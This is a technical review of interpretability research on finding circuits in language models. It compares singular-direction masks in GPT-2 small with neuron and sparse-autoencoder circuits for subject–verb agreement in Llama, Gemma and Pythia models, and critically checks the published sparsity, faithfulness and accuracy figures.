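Transformers also add constants, called biases, after most multiplications. SVD applies only to matrices, so Ahmad and colleagues folded the biases in. They put a 1 in front of every input vector and the bias in an extra row at the top of the matrix:

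x W + b = [1, x] · [b; W]

The twelve heads in a layer share one output bias, so each output-value matrix includes a twelfth of it. This adds one direction to the 64 the matrix would otherwise have. With two matrices per head and two per MLP layer, GPT-2 small has 312 matrices to decompose.

### One mask value per direction

Each direction has its own mask value m_k between 0 and 1. In the output-value and MLP matrices, whatever the mask removes comes from a counterfactual prompt instead, so that direction k contributes

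σ_k ((m_k x + (1 − m_k) x′) · u_k) v_kᵀ

where x is the input on the ordinary prompt and x′ the stored input from the counterfactual one.

Suppose the small matrix above receives (1, 0) on the ordinary prompt and (0, 1) on the counterfactual one. Removing the second direction replaces its contribution with the counterfactual value, so the output becomes (2, 2) + (−1, 1) = (1, 3) instead of (3, 1), which reverses the answer. Removing the first direction changes nothing, because the two inputs have the same sum and the counterfactual prompt therefore supplies the same value. A circuit can thus omit the first direction even though it is twice as strong as the second.

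In query-key matrices, by contrast, nothing replaces the removed directions, which amounts to zero ablation. Ahmad and colleagues explain that scores from the two prompts would otherwise compete inside the same softmax. The counterfactual prompt has almost the same wording, so it could produce a similar score, and training might then suppress a direction that the task needs. The resulting circuits therefore combine two kinds of ablation. A head that loses all its query-key directions gives every token a score of zero and attends equally to all the tokens it can see.

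Training minimises a loss equal to the KL divergence plus λ times the sum of the mask values, with λ = 0.00015. Keeping a direction in full therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces the KL divergence by more than 0.00015 nats. Ahmad and colleagues trained the masks on 1,000 prompts each for the indirect-object and pronoun tasks and 2,000 for greater-than, and tested them on separate prompts.

Ahmad and colleagues count a direction as active if its mask value is above 0.01. This is strict, because a direction at 2% of its strength adds as much to the circuit's size as one at full strength. Three directions that the paper examines closely have mask values of 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97. Conmy and colleagues and Bhaskar and colleagues describe a final step that rounds mask values to 0 or 1, but Ahmad and colleagues don't. Their KL figures therefore seem to come from a model in which some directions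 work at half strength, and rounding could make the match worse.

### The results on three tasks

In the pronoun task, the model predicts the next word in sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". The other two tasks are the indirect-object and greater-than tasks from the work on heads and edges. The paper reports sparsity only as percentages, so the table's direction counts are calculated from the matrix sizes.

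| Task | Relative sparsity | Full sparsity | Directions left (calculated) | KL | Exact match | Accuracy, circuit | Accuracy, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.32% | 98.66% | about 3,213 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Greater-than | 95.21% | 99.26% | about 1,773 | 0.23 | 0.33 | not given | not given |
| Gender pronoun | 96.81% | 99.51% | about 1,181 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

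The pronoun circuit is the smallest and matches the full model most closely. Its accuracy is two points below the full model's, within the four-point spread reported for each figure. On the indirect-object task, accuracy falls by nine points. The full model's 79% on this task is lower than the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, probably because they only checked whether the model ranked the right name above the wrong one, while accuracy here seems to require ranking it above every other token.

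Ahmad and colleagues do not define exact match. If the term has its usual meaning, the circuit and the full model agree on the top token for 77% of the indirect-object prompts. Combined with the two accuracies, this would imply that the full model is right and the circuit is wrong on between 9% and 16% of prompts.

The indirect-object circuit reproduces the model's behaviour about as closely as the one from Edge Pruning, which had a KL of 0.20 to 0.25 with roughly 1,100 edges. The two results come from similar data, since Ahmad and colleagues used Bhaskar and colleagues' counterfactual prompts. With the finer unit, the list of parts is about three times as long, although each part is a much smaller piece of the network.

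### What the percentages are percentages of

Relative sparsity divides by the directions that have a nonzero strength and are therefore open to pruning. There are 64 in each query-key matrix and 65 in each output-value matrix. The two matrices of an MLP layer use every direction that their size allows, which is 769 and 768. The total is

144 × (64 + 65) + 12 × (769 + 768) = 18,576 + 18,444 = 37,020

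Full sparsity divides by all the directions that matrices of that size could have, including the empty ones. A matrix can have at most as many directions as the length of its shorter side, so every head now counts for 769 + 768 directions as well:

(144 + 12) × (769 + 768) = 239,772

These two totals reproduce the published percentages in all three rows. On the indirect-object task, for example, 8.68% of 37,020 is 3,213, which is 1.34% of 239,772 and matches the reported full sparsity of 98.66%. The paper's appendix says the larger total covers only the output-value matrices, but this seems to be a mistake, because with those matrices alone a relative sparsity of 91.32% would correspond to a full sparsity of 99.27%, not 98.66%.

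Full sparsity overstates how much the search pruned. Of the 239,772 directions, 202,752 have zero strength and contribute nothing to any computation, so a mask that prunes nothing already scores 84.6%. The search raises this to 98.66%. Relative sparsity excludes the zero-strength directions, so its value of 91.32% is the better summary of what the search achieved.

Even the relative figure can make the circuit sound smaller than it is. Its 3,213 directions are as many as 25 whole heads or two MLP layers contain. Ahmad and colleagues write that the masks activate "only a handful of directions per layer", but by this count the indirect-object circuit averages 268 per layer and the pronoun circuit 98. The phrase fits single matrices better, where the averages are about ten and four.

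It is also hard to judge how much the choice of directions matters. A useful comparison would keep the same number of directions, chosen either at random or by strength. According to the paper, the learned masks have a substantially lower KL than both alternatives, but the numbers are missing from the appendix it cites. A KL of 0.21 may be far better than a crude selection would achieve, or only moderately better.

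### The greater-than puzzle

The greater-than circuit has nearly the same KL as the indirect-object circuit but less than half the exact match. The difference between the tasks could explain much of the gap in exact match.

Suppose that on an indirect-object prompt the full model gives the right name a probability of 80%, the other name 10%, and everything else 10%. A circuit that changes the top answer must at least make the two names equally likely. The smallest change that does this gives each name 45%, and its KL divergence from the full model is 0.31 nats. On this task, a circuit with a low KL divergence is therefore unlikely to have a different top answer.

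In a greater-than prompt such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", any number from 15 to 99 is a valid continuation, and the model can spread its probability over many of them. If the top number gets 11% and the next one 10%, changing both to 10.5% makes them tie but adds only about 0.0002 nats of KL. Near-ties like this can therefore lower exact match with almost no rise in KL.

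This does not fully explain the greater-than circuit's result. Its average KL is 0.23, about a thousand times what such a near-tie requires, so the circuit must change the distribution in other ways too. Whether those changes matter depends on which answers become more likely. If the full model's top answer is 28, a circuit answer of 41 is also valid and 09 is not, but exact match counts both as mismatches. The probability difference between valid and invalid years, which Conmy and colleagues used for their greater-than circuit, would distinguish these cases, but Ahmad and colleagues don't report it. They describe the impact of pruning on performance as minimal for both the greater-than and the pronoun task. The accuracies support that for pronouns, but they report no task score that would support it for greater-than.

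### What single directions do

The masks agree fairly well with the circuit found by hand. On the indirect-object task, the name movers, backup name movers and negative heads have the highest average mask values in their query-key matrices, and heads with no known role are mostly close to zero. The search did not use the list of heads from that circuit, so the agreement is some evidence that it found the same mechanism.

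Ahmad and colleagues looked most closely at head 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero), one of the name movers. Each direction of its query-key matrix adds one term to every attention score, and they interpreted three of these directions.

- The 1st direction (mask value 0.53) gives a very high score to the first token of the text and almost none to the others. It does this on other tasks too, and other heads have similar directions.
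- The 7th direction (0.64) separates names from actions. Names such as "Jerry" score +3.5 on average, and verbs such as "went" and "gave" score −4.4.
- The 28th direction (0.97) favours names, especially at their first mention. "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.

The 28th direction responds to more than names, since the word "and" scored between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than the second "Kevin". Both names in the opening clause also score highly, but only one of them is the answer, so the head has to combine this direction with information from elsewhere to solve the task.

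In head 9.9, another name mover, the 16th direction scores the second mention of a name 2.31 points lower than the first. Wang and colleagues had attributed the suppression of the repeated name to separate, mostly earlier heads, so these functions may be less neatly divided between heads than in their diagram. Some other interpretations are weaker. The 20th direction of head 10.0 attends more to the right name in 54% to 59% of cases, barely better than guessing if the comparison is between two names.

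A direction can also behave usefully and still be left out of the circuit. On the greater-than task, head 9.1 has to find the two-digit year the answer must exceed. Its 31st and 3rd directions give that token the highest score on 100% and 99.8% of prompts respectively, and both have a mask value of 1. The 26th direction picks the same token on 90.9% of prompts but has a mask value of 0.00003, presumably because the other directions are enough to reproduce the behaviour. The full model still uses the 26th, so a description based only on the directions kept in the circuit would miss part of what the model does.

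### Directions that write "he" and "she"

Each direction v_k in an output-value matrix is the same on every prompt, and only its amount varies. Multiplying v_k by the model's final matrix shows which tokens the direction makes more or less likely. Ahmad and colleagues call these fixed patterns of token scores logit receptors. Some have obvious meanings. For example, the strongest direction of head 10.9 raises the scores of "her" and "she". Its average activation (the amount of u_k in the input) is +0.65 on prompts about women and −0.27 on prompts about men.

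The strongest direction of head 11.7 also raises feminine pronouns, and its singular value of 22.07 is more than twice that of the direction in head 10.9, but the search gave it a mask value of almost zero. Its activation is about the same on prompts about women (0.77) and about men (0.76), so it pushes towards "she" on both. As with the first direction of the small matrix above, replacing its value with one from a prompt of the other gender changes almost nothing. Zero ablation would remove the push, so the search might well have to keep the direction.

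To test whether such directions cause the model's choice, the experimenters replaced their activations with the average for the opposite gender. They did this at the last token of the final residual stream, on 150 prompts about men and 156 about women. They also tried scaling the change.

| Size of the change | "he" answers that became "she" | "she" answers that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 83.5% | 4.7% |
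| 2 times | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 times | 100% | 100% |

The natural size is the most informative because it keeps the activations at values the model produces. At this size, the intervention works well one way and hardly at all the other. On prompts about women, it lowers the average logit difference from 2.84 to 1.01, so these directions carry much of the evidence for "she", but not enough to determine the answer. The paper's claim that such interventions flip predictions "with perfect accuracy" holds only for amplified changes. At twenty times the natural size, the logit difference reaches about −42, far outside the model's normal range.

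### Are singular directions the model's own units?

Ahmad and colleagues name several limits of their work. They decomposed each matrix separately, so they could have missed functions that depend on several matrices together. They tested one small model on three simple tasks. Training the masks to match the output does not establish what causal role each direction plays. They also acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to meaningful steps in the computation, which is the limit most relevant to circuit size.

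SVD always returns perpendicular directions, whether or not the model uses perpendicular ones. Imagine a matrix that does two jobs. One job reads the direction (1, 0) and writes the same direction, and the other does this for (0.6, 0.8). Adding them gives

[1 0; 0 0] + [0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64] = [1.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64]

The SVD of the sum has one direction of strength 1.6 along (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two jobs, and a perpendicular direction of strength 0.4. Both are mixtures of the original jobs. The masks can only weaken these mixtures, so no choice of mask values can remove one job and leave the other intact. If a task needed only the first job, a faithful circuit would still have to keep both singular directions, and the count would be two instead of one. Ahmad and colleagues mention this restriction and suggest letting the directions shift slightly during training.

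The decomposition is not unique when two singular values are equal, because any rotation of the two directions within their plane is equally valid.

### Sparse signals between heads

One reason to think that singular directions are nevertheless special comes from earlier work on the same model. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split individual attention scores into the contributions of the 64 query-key directions. The score that a head gives to a pair of tokens x_i and x_j is

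score = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

Some contributions are positive and others negative. Franco and Crovella treat the largest group of contributions whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. For example, if the contributions are 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four add up to −1 and count as noise. The signal is 9 + 5 = 14, close to the true score of 13.

The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The number varied with the head's function. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, relied mainly on a single direction. Head 8.6, which helps to suppress the repeated name, consistently used about six. Head 3.0, which detects a second occurrence of the same token, used a wide range of directions, as expected if it must compare everything about two tokens. The signals had similarly few terms on ordinary text unrelated to the task.

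The noise rule can make scores look sparser than they are, because it discards sizeable positive terms whenever negative ones offset them. Franco and Crovella note that the strongly negative terms matter for keeping a head from attending to a token. They analysed only cases where a head puts more than half its attention on one token, and left out attention to the first token.

They then used the signals to trace connections between heads. For each head, they projected the outputs of all earlier heads onto the few directions in the signal to find which ones supplied it. They kept the smallest group of earlier heads that accounted for 70% of the total, then repeated the step for those heads. The trace started from three name movers and covered 256 prompts. It needed only one ordinary run of the model and no counterfactual prompts. When they skipped the SVD and used the whole residual vectors,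 many heads appeared to contribute, and the trace missed most of the known connections.

The most frequent connections linked 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads in the hand-found circuit that such a trace could reach. Some of the other 10 may be false positives, while others may be real parts of the mechanism that the manual search missed. For example, head 2.8 attends to the verb of giving and passes information to head 4.11.

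Franco and Crovella tested the connections by subtracting the signal from an earlier head's output. The change was usually less than 1% of the length of the residual vector, but it lowered the logit difference for almost all the connections they tested. Adding the signal a second time usually raised it. Exceptions included some connections into head 9.6 where removing the signal lowered the attention score but improved the answer.

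These counts are not comparable with those of Ahmad and colleagues. Two or three directions are enough to account for one head's score for one pair of tokens in one prompt, whereas a mask has to work for every prompt in the task. Across its attention events, head 9.9 used more directions, including 12 that each appeared in at least 100 events. Franco and Crovella also never tested whether the trace alone could do the task by ablating everything outside it.

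### Why a head's directions might line up with features

The second reason is theoretical. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when the singular directions of a query-key matrix should match the model's features. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept and affects what the model does.

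The true features of a real language model are unknown, so the paper uses a toy model in which the features are visible. Each token is a sum of features, and each feature is present with a certain probability and at a random strength. There are more features than dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. The model has to recover the strengths from the sum, which penalises overlap between features. An attention head also has to attend from one token to another when each contains one feature of a specified pair. Training adjusts both the features and the head.

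The simplest version had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to respond to one pair of them. After training, the head's matrix had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two features. Scoring this pair high and all others low requires the matrix to map each of the two features onto the other, which is what defines a pair of singular vectors.

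Several pairs can align together only if the relevant features are perpendicular, and training also made them so. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of interest, the 40 relevant features became perpendicular to the rest, and all of them aligned. Alignment began with the pair that mattered most to the head. The singular vectors tended to move first, and the features then shifted towards them. Overlap raises the training loss here and training can remove it, unlike in my two-job example, where the overlapping jobs are fixed.

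Franco and colleagues also proved some of this. If the features are evenly spread in all directions and the head needs only one pair, the match is exact. If the spread is slightly uneven, with deviations e_X and e_Y for the features in the two tokens, the angle θ between feature and singular vector satisfies

sin θ < τ / (1 − τ), where τ = 4 e_X e_Y + 2 e_X + 2 e_Y

as long as τ is below 1 and both deviations are below one half. The guarantee weakens quickly. Deviations of 0.05 give τ = 0.21 and a maximum angle of about 15 degrees, while deviations of 0.1 allow about 52 degrees. The theorem also concerns a single pair. For several pairs, the evidence is mostly the toy experiments, together with a proof that a second pair will turn perpendicular to a first one that has already aligned, provided that this does not make attention worse.

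The toy model shows where singular vectors can fail to align with features. When a head had more feature pairs to detect than dimensions, the most important pairs each had their own direction, while the least important shared the weakest one. In another test, with four pairs and a head of exactly four dimensions, two of the pairs had a similarity of only 0.24 (where 1 means the same direction) with the singular vectors expected for them. In such cases, counting directions would not give the number of features.

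Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment in real models. If features line up with singular directions and only a few features are present, only a few directions should contribute to the attention score. Using an indirect-object prompt, they followed twelve heads of Pythia-160M through training. The contributions became much more concentrated, and by the end one to four directions were typically enough to account for the attention. The concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values unchanged, so it was not just a result of a few large singular values. In several heads, the largest contributions came from directions with the smallest singular values.

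This is good evidence that the SVD finds directions that matter to a head, but it does not establish that each one is a feature. When the two-job matrix receives the input (1, 0) for both tokens, the score is 1.36, and 1.28 of that comes from the first singular direction. The score looks almost perfectly sparse, although that direction is 27 degrees away from the job being done. Franco and colleagues allow for features that spread over a few singular directions, and they mention that some directions may instead reflect uneven clustering of activations. They did not examine features in real models directly, but relied on studies that found singular directions interpretable. One of these, by Ahmad and colleagues, assumed the alignment between features and singular directions that needs justifying.

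The argument also applies only to query-key matrices, which account for 9,216 of the 37,020 directions that Ahmad and colleagues could prune, or about a quarter. Half of the directions belong to the MLP layers, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A singular direction of an MLP layer's first matrix generally spreads over many neurons, so its effect on the output depends on what the other directions contribute to the same neurons. This makes individual neurons more plausible as the natural units in those layers.

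## Neurons against autoencoder features: subject–verb agreement

Until recently, most researchers expected circuits of neurons to be too large to be useful, although neurons look like the natural units of an MLP layer. They instead trained separate networks, called sparse autoencoders (SAEs), to rewrite the model's activations as "features", and searched for circuits among these. Much of the evidence on which unit gives smaller circuits comes from one grammatical task, subject–verb agreement. In 2024, features seemed to give much smaller circuits than neurons. Arora and colleagues have since found that circuits of neurons are about as small if the experimenter measures the neurons at the right place in the MLP layer.

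### Four templates

The model reads the beginning of an English sentence and must continue it with a verb that agrees with the subject. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) adapted the benchmark for this task from an older dataset. The benchmark has four templates, and each prompt has a counterfactual partner that requires the other verb form.

| Template | Prompt | Verb | Counterfactual prompt | Verb |
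|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

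In the bottom two rows, a second noun comes between the subject and its verb. To choose "does" after "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to match the singular "athlete" and ignore the plural "managers". The task score is the logit difference between the two forms of the verb.

### The case for features

Researchers considered neurons poor units for describing circuits because many are active in several unrelated situations. For instance, one neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". A concept such as "plural" could also be spread over many neurons, and a faithful circuit would then have to keep all of them, along with everything else they do.

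An SAE is meant to undo this mixing. It writes an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each feature has a fixed direction v_i, and f_i is the amount of that feature on the current input. The vector b is constant, and the error ε is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training penalises both the size of the error and the sum of the amounts, so most of the amounts are zero on any one input. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small research model, on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input vector had dimensions, and the errors still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

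They then treated the features and error terms as nodes of the model, estimated each node's effect on the task score, kept the nodes above a threshold and mean-ablated the rest. On average over the four templates, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. With neurons instead of features, about 1,500 were needed to explain half of it. When they removed the circuit instead, ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the performance, while it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *RelP* on three of the templates with a different way of scoring nodes, and again found about 100 features against about 1,500 neurons.

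These counts leave out the earliest layers, where nodes tend to respond to specific words. The test sentences contained words that the search had not seen, so Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards. The average also seems to hide differences between templates. The circuit they drew for agreement across a relative clause has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

The most important qualification is that Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of the vectors they studied, which were attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. None of these coordinates is an MLP neuron in the sense used above, so their experiment compared features only with output coordinates.

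### Before or after the output projection

Suppose only one neuron in an MLP layer is active, with a value of 2 and output weights of (1, −1, 3, 2). The layer then adds (2, −2, 6, 4) to the residual stream. An experimenter has to keep one node if they count neurons before this multiplication, but four if they count coordinates after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates, and a single neuron generally changes nearly all of them.

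The coordinates before the projection are special because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. After the projection, the model could use almost any other set of perpendicular axes for its residual stream and compute the same thing. Arora and colleagues suggest that this difference is why neurons give smaller circuits.

They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of prompts per template to find the circuit and 40 other pairs to evaluate it. For each kind of node, they ranked all the nodes by an attribution score, kept the top k, mean-ablated the others and plotted faithfulness and the completeness score against k. At similar scores, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The difference is even larger as a fraction of all nodes of each kind, because each layer has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates.

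The attribution scores may help explain this. Neurons' scores vary more and reach more extreme values than those of the other kinds of node, so a few top-ranked neurons can account for more of the effect. The top-ranked neurons are also spread across the model's layers, while the top-ranked output coordinates are mostly in the last two.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

Moving the measurement to before the projection closed most of the gap between neurons and features. The remaining gap depended on how the nodes were ranked.

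Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, as Marks and colleagues had. For a node with value v(x) on the ordinary prompt and v(x′) on the counterfactual one, the score is

score_IG(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · (1/n) Σ_i ∂m/∂v, with the slope taken at v = v(x′) + (i/n)(v(x) − v(x′))

for i from 1 to n, where m is the logit difference. EAP-IG, described above for edges, moves the whole input from one prompt to the other. This version moves only the node in question and leaves the rest of the model as it is on the ordinary prompt. With n = 10, it takes ten backward passes, and the estimates can still be noisy in a deep model.

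Relevance patching (RelP) needs one backward pass:

score_RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m_R/∂v

Here m_R is the same logit difference, but with the slope calculated in a simplified version of the model that is easier to differentiate. The simplification has four rules:

- Llama rescales the vector before each attention and MLP layer, and RelP treats the scaling factor as a constant.
- RelP treats the attention weights α_ij as constants, so that a head becomes a fixed weighted sum.
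- Llama's nonlinear function is z · s(z), where s(z) lies between 0 and 1. RelP treats s(z) as a constant.
- Each neuron's value in Llama is a product of two numbers, both calculated from the layer's input. RelP halves the gradient wherever it passes through such a product.

The third rule corrects scores that would otherwise be misleadingly low. The function z · s(z) reaches its minimum of −0.28 at z = −1.28. The slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient attributes none of this output to the input. If s(z) is held at 0.22, the slope is 0.22 and the input's score is −1.28 × 0.22 ≈ −0.28, which is the full output.

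The fourth rule prevents double counting. If a neuron computes z × z and z is 3, the output is 9 and the slope is 6. Multiplying the slope by the input gives 18, twice the output, so the rule halves it. Together, the rules ensure that scores measured from a baseline of zero add up to the same total at every layer.

RelP treats attention weights as constant, so it ignores any effect that a neuron has by changing where a head attends. But Arora and colleagues use the simplified model only to rank neurons, and test the resulting circuits in the original model. If RelP missed important neurons, the circuits would have low faithfulness.

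Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked RelP against real replacements on 100 indirect-object prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for the ordinary gradient estimate and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. RelP may have little advantage when the nodes are whole heads and MLP layers. Arora and colleagues used a benchmark of five tasks that averages the distance between faithfulness and 1 over many circuit sizes. For Llama 3.1, the average distance was 0.08 for both RelP and plain EAP, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking, though they call RelP the best method on the benchmark.

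### About 200 neurons

In the agreement task, RelP clearly helped with MLP neurons. A circuit of about 200 neurons reached a faithfulness close to 1 and a completeness score close to 0. RelP helped only slightly with SAE features on MLP outputs and not at all with those in the residual stream, so the neuron and feature circuits were about the same size. The SAEs came from a public collection for the same model and had eight times as many features as coordinates.

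Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons across its 32 layers at each token position. Over the five words of "The secretaries near the cars", that makes about 2.3 million possible nodes, and 200 is less than 0.01% of them. This percentage covers only the MLP layers. Arora and colleagues tested each kind of node separately, so the attention heads apparently worked as usual while they ablated neurons. Some of those heads must carry the subject's number to the position just before the verb, but the count of 200 doesn't include them. The result also doesn't rule out that the ablated neurons have effects that cancel each other.

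The connections between neurons are far less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues scored up to 500,000 edges per prompt among the 1,000 top-ranked neurons. They needed about 100,000 edges to get a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many to read through, unlike a list of 200 neurons.

Prompts that don't come from templates may have no counterfactual to use as a baseline. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the search with only the ordinary prompts and a baseline of zero, so that a node's score is v(x) times the slope. With both mean and zero ablation, MLP neurons again gave much smaller circuits than the other coordinates, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The score still requires a wrong verb to compare with the right one.

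The missing baseline could in principle make circuits larger, because a neuron that pushes equally towards "are" on every prompt has a paired score of zero but can have a high unpaired score on a plural prompt. This push largely cancels out when the prompts contain as many singular as plural subjects. In a later experiment with balanced prompts on another model, the two versions of RelP ranked the top 50 neurons identically.

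**Other models.** The results were similar for Gemma 2, a family of models from Google. In the version with 2 billion weights, circuits of neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. In both this version and the one with 9 billion weights, circuits of neurons were nearly as small as circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues also tried SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on the smaller model, and the larger SAE did not give noticeably smaller circuits.

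### What counts as a node

The figure of 200 counts a neuron once for each token position where it appears. For example, in a 500-node circuit for the template with a prepositional phrase, the neuron that has negative values on English plural subjects appears at the subject, the preposition and the last noun, so it accounts for three of the 500 nodes.

Arora and colleagues apply this rule to features as well, so it doesn't obviously favour either neurons or features. It could still distort the comparison if one kind stays active over more positions than the other.

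Error terms affect only the SAE circuits, and they make these circuits look smaller. Arora and colleagues, like Marks and colleagues, include an error term as a single node if its attribution score is high enough. For an MLP output in Llama 3.1 8B, that node is a vector of 4,096 numbers. If the autoencoders reconstructed nothing, the error terms would contain the full MLP outputs. With 32 layers and five words, 160 error nodes would then reproduce all the MLP outputs perfectly. This "feature circuit" would contain no features, but it would be smaller than the circuit of 200 neurons.

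*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, describes the use of error terms as an incentive problem. A worse SAE moves more information into its error terms, so a circuit needs fewer nodes to reach a given faithfulness. Marks and colleagues themselves wrote that error terms "cannot be fairly compared to neurons", and also tested circuits without them. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. But comparing neurons with SAE circuits that lack error terms isn't fair either, because it penalises features for an imperfect reconstruction, and neurons have nothing to reconstruct. Neurons roughly matched SAE circuits that could use error terms, which is stronger evidence for neurons than a match without those terms would have been.

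The Gemma 9B experiments avoided error terms by using only four SAEs, placed about ten layers apart in the residual stream. The experimenters learned a mask over all the features together instead of ranking them one by one. For agreement across a relative clause, the masks needed fewer features than integrated gradients for the same faithfulness, though the difference was smaller than on other tasks. Ablating one 55-node circuit in the full model reduced the logit difference to about zero.

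These 55 nodes describe what information is present at four depths of the model, not how the layers in between compute it. Counting features in the residual stream can also count the same information more than once. Information that the model stores early and uses late needs a feature in every SAE along the way, even if no layer changes it. An MLP neuron counts only once, because its output stays in the stream.

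A small number of nodes is only useful if people can interpret them. Crowdworkers recruited by Marks and colleagues rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, but the neurons were again output coordinates. Arora and colleagues looked through the MLP neurons in their 500-node circuit and found plausible roles for many of the top-ranked ones. Middle-layer neurons encode the noun's number at the subject and preposition positions, and last-layer neurons encode the verb's number just before the verb appears. One neuron is active on plural nouns in several languages. The automatic descriptions are less convincing; for example, the description of one of the highest-ranked neurons at the subject mentions production processes.

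Arora and colleagues also traced neurons for a two-step question that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

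### Eighteen neurons and one head

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons each. For sentences such as "The guard near the doctors", the circuit includes 18 neurons and the attention head that carries the subject's number. Ten of the neurons are in layers 1 to 12 at the subject, and the other eight are in layers 14 and 15 at the position just before the verb.

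The two measures in the study start from the agreement gap G, the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. On 192 test pairs, the gap averages 3.48 on the ordinary prompts. On the counterfactual prompts, where the other verb is right, it is −3.48. Then

necessity = (G − G after mean-ablating the circuit) ÷ G

sufficiency = (G − G after giving the circuit its counterfactual values) ÷ (G − G on the counterfactual prompts)

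For example, when Yao and colleagues set the 18 neurons and the head to their values on the counterfactual prompts, the gap fell from 3.48 to −2.29. This drop of 5.77 is 83% of the possible 6.96.

| Parts changed | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The head alone | 67% | 68% |
| The head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| Whole region searched | 83% | 88% |

The whole region consists of the same head and all of the about 115,000 MLP neurons in the same layers at the same two positions. The circuit contains only one in 6,000 of these neurons and has nearly the same effect, but the head alone produces most of this effect. The ten earlier neurons act mainly through the head, so they can add little once the experimenter sets the head's value directly. The table therefore doesn't show how much they matter by themselves.

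The head also affects agreement mainly through one direction in its output. Before the final projection, this output has 256 dimensions, and Yao and colleagues trained a search to find the direction that matters most for agreement. Changing only that direction gives 71% on both measures, slightly more than changing the whole head, because the other 255 dimensions weakly push the model toward the wrong answer.

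Sufficiency here differs from the faithfulness that Arora and colleagues measure, because the rest of the model stays intact and the experimenters test only whether the circuit can override it. The 83% therefore can't be compared with the near-perfect scores of the 200-neuron circuit. Yao and colleagues ran one test closer to faithfulness, in which they left the circuit alone and gave all the other neurons in the region values from random sentences. The gap was 3.54 when the subjects of those sentences had the opposite grammatical number and 3.68 when they had the same number, so the other neurons carry little information about number.

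The region leaves out some of the mechanism. Another head, in layer 15, and neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number. The region also excludes the first MLP layer, because ablating it at the subject severely damages the model's predictions. Yao and colleagues suspect that this layer first works out the subject's number. They present the circuit as one route through the model rather than the complete mechanism.

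They also built the 18-neuron circuit partly by hand. They started with 21 candidates, most from a RelP ranking and a few from another method, and removed three that made almost no difference. They don't claim that 18 is the minimum. All 18 are among the top 35 neurons in the RelP ranking, so the automatic method alone would have found them with a list of 35.

The ten neurons at the subject detect plurals. One in layer 5 has an average value of 3.31 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on both singular nouns and words that aren't nouns, so these neurons don't distinguish a singular subject from the absence of a noun. Of the eight later neurons, three push towards the right verb and five against it. Ablating all five widens the gap by 25%, so they resemble the negative heads in the indirect-object circuit. Yao and colleagues kept them to represent the model's mechanism better.

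Yao and colleagues then tested the circuit on sentences that they had not used to find it.

| Test | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Subject relative clause ("The guard that liked the doctor") | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause ("The guard that the doctor liked") | 76% | 80% |
| No words in between ("The guard") | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The Wikipedia result is good evidence that the circuit works beyond one template, although the sentences are less varied than ordinary text. All of them begin with "The" and the subject, as in "The walls of the nave are", and most continue with a prepositional phrase. The experimenters wrote the counterfactual versions by hand and changed past-tense verbs to the present. Using new subjects or new verbs in the original template made little difference to sufficiency, which was 82% and 85% respectively.

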